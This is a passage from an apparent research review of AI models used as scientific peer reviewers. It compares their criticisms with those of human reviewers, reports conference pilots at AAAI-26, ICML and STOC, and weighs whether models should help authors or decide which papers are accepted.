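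Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. Bianchi and colleagues considered 86 of the 263 potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. When they ran the checker on 2,500 published papers, it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. A rule that rejected every paper with a reported mistake would therefore reject nearly all of them, even if every report were correct.

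### Comparing model and human criticisms

Many criticisms in a review concern methods or missing evidence, and it is less clear whether these are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three models, which could read the supplementary files, run code and search the web.

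The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism that got the top rating at all three steps counted as "fully positive". For each paper, the scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
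|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models' criticisms were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms were more significant. This may be partly because the instructions limited each model to its five main points, while people had no limit. GPT-5.2 made about four criticisms per paper and the best human about ten. At these error rates, a GPT-5.2 review would contain about 0.6 wrong criticisms and the human's about 0.8.

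The scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two of them rated the same 908 criticisms and agreed on the correctness of 86%, but mostly on criticisms that both judged correct. The study's agreement statistics imply that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Small differences in correctness between reviewers are therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

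About 26% of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, but the scientists judged 82% of these correct, almost the same share as for the rest.

The scientists' written comments help explain the models' mistakes. The most common complaint was that a model's review did not reflect the norms of the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to release it. The model had in effect added a requirement, as models that judge code do. Models also reported that material was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

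### What happened at conferences

In a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference, all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled model review, without a score or recommendation, in addition to the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* on 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated model reviews better than human ones on six of nine questions, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points). They rated model reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

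Authors favoured the model reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because human reviews came with scores that might get their papers rejected. Participation was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

Google offered authors a review from its Paper Assistant Tool before they submitted to ICML or STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the ICML authors who answered a survey found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 65% considered it mostly or entirely factual. At STOC, the figures were 93% and 56%. Many respondents evidently found the review helpful even though they did not consider it mostly factual.

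The tool also found serious problems. Of the ICML respondents, 35% said it had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, although *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes this as a share of theory-paper authors only. At STOC, the figure was 12%. Google built the tool and ran the survey, which drew 857 responses for more than 4,700 reviewed papers.

### Aid or decision-maker

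The case for giving model reviews to authors is strong, because they know their own paper and can often dismiss a false alarm quickly, and a real error does them much less harm if it is found before publication. At the precision that Bianchi and colleagues measured, four of every five reported mistakes are real, so checking them is a good use of an author's time. Long lists are less attractive. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. Ten runs would leave the author with about 100 points to check for one critical error. Public users of OpenAIReview voted on few of its comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. A model classified 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms and 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed.

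Reviewers have more trouble checking a model's claims than authors do, because they did not write the paper and may have several others to read. At AAAI-26, 47% of the committee members who responded said the model had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The survey could not show whether those changes were improvements.

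Much less evidence supports letting models decide which papers to accept. Some models give inflated scores, and a long list of real but minor mistakes is little help in judging whether a paper is worth publishing. Alharbi also had Qwen2.5-VL read the reviews and the paper and make the final decision. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average model score of at least 6.

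Models also repeat one another. In the comparison of *Nature* papers, 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two models made the same point, compared with 3% for two people. If a conference relied on a few models, their shared blind spots could affect thousands of papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) also found that its model reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by models. In the 15 pairs where the scores most favoured the model-written paper, people preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their judgments and the model-written one in 33%. This is weak evidence of unfairness because the researchers picked the most extreme pairs.

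The best argument for using models to make decisions is that human decisions are unreliable too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers in 2021, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker of two papers 83% of the time, without being asked to rank them. But those pairs matched papers from the top and bottom of the range, which are the easiest to tell apart. To justify using a model for decisions, a conference would need to show that it does at least as well as a second human committee on borderline papers, and none of these studies made that comparison.
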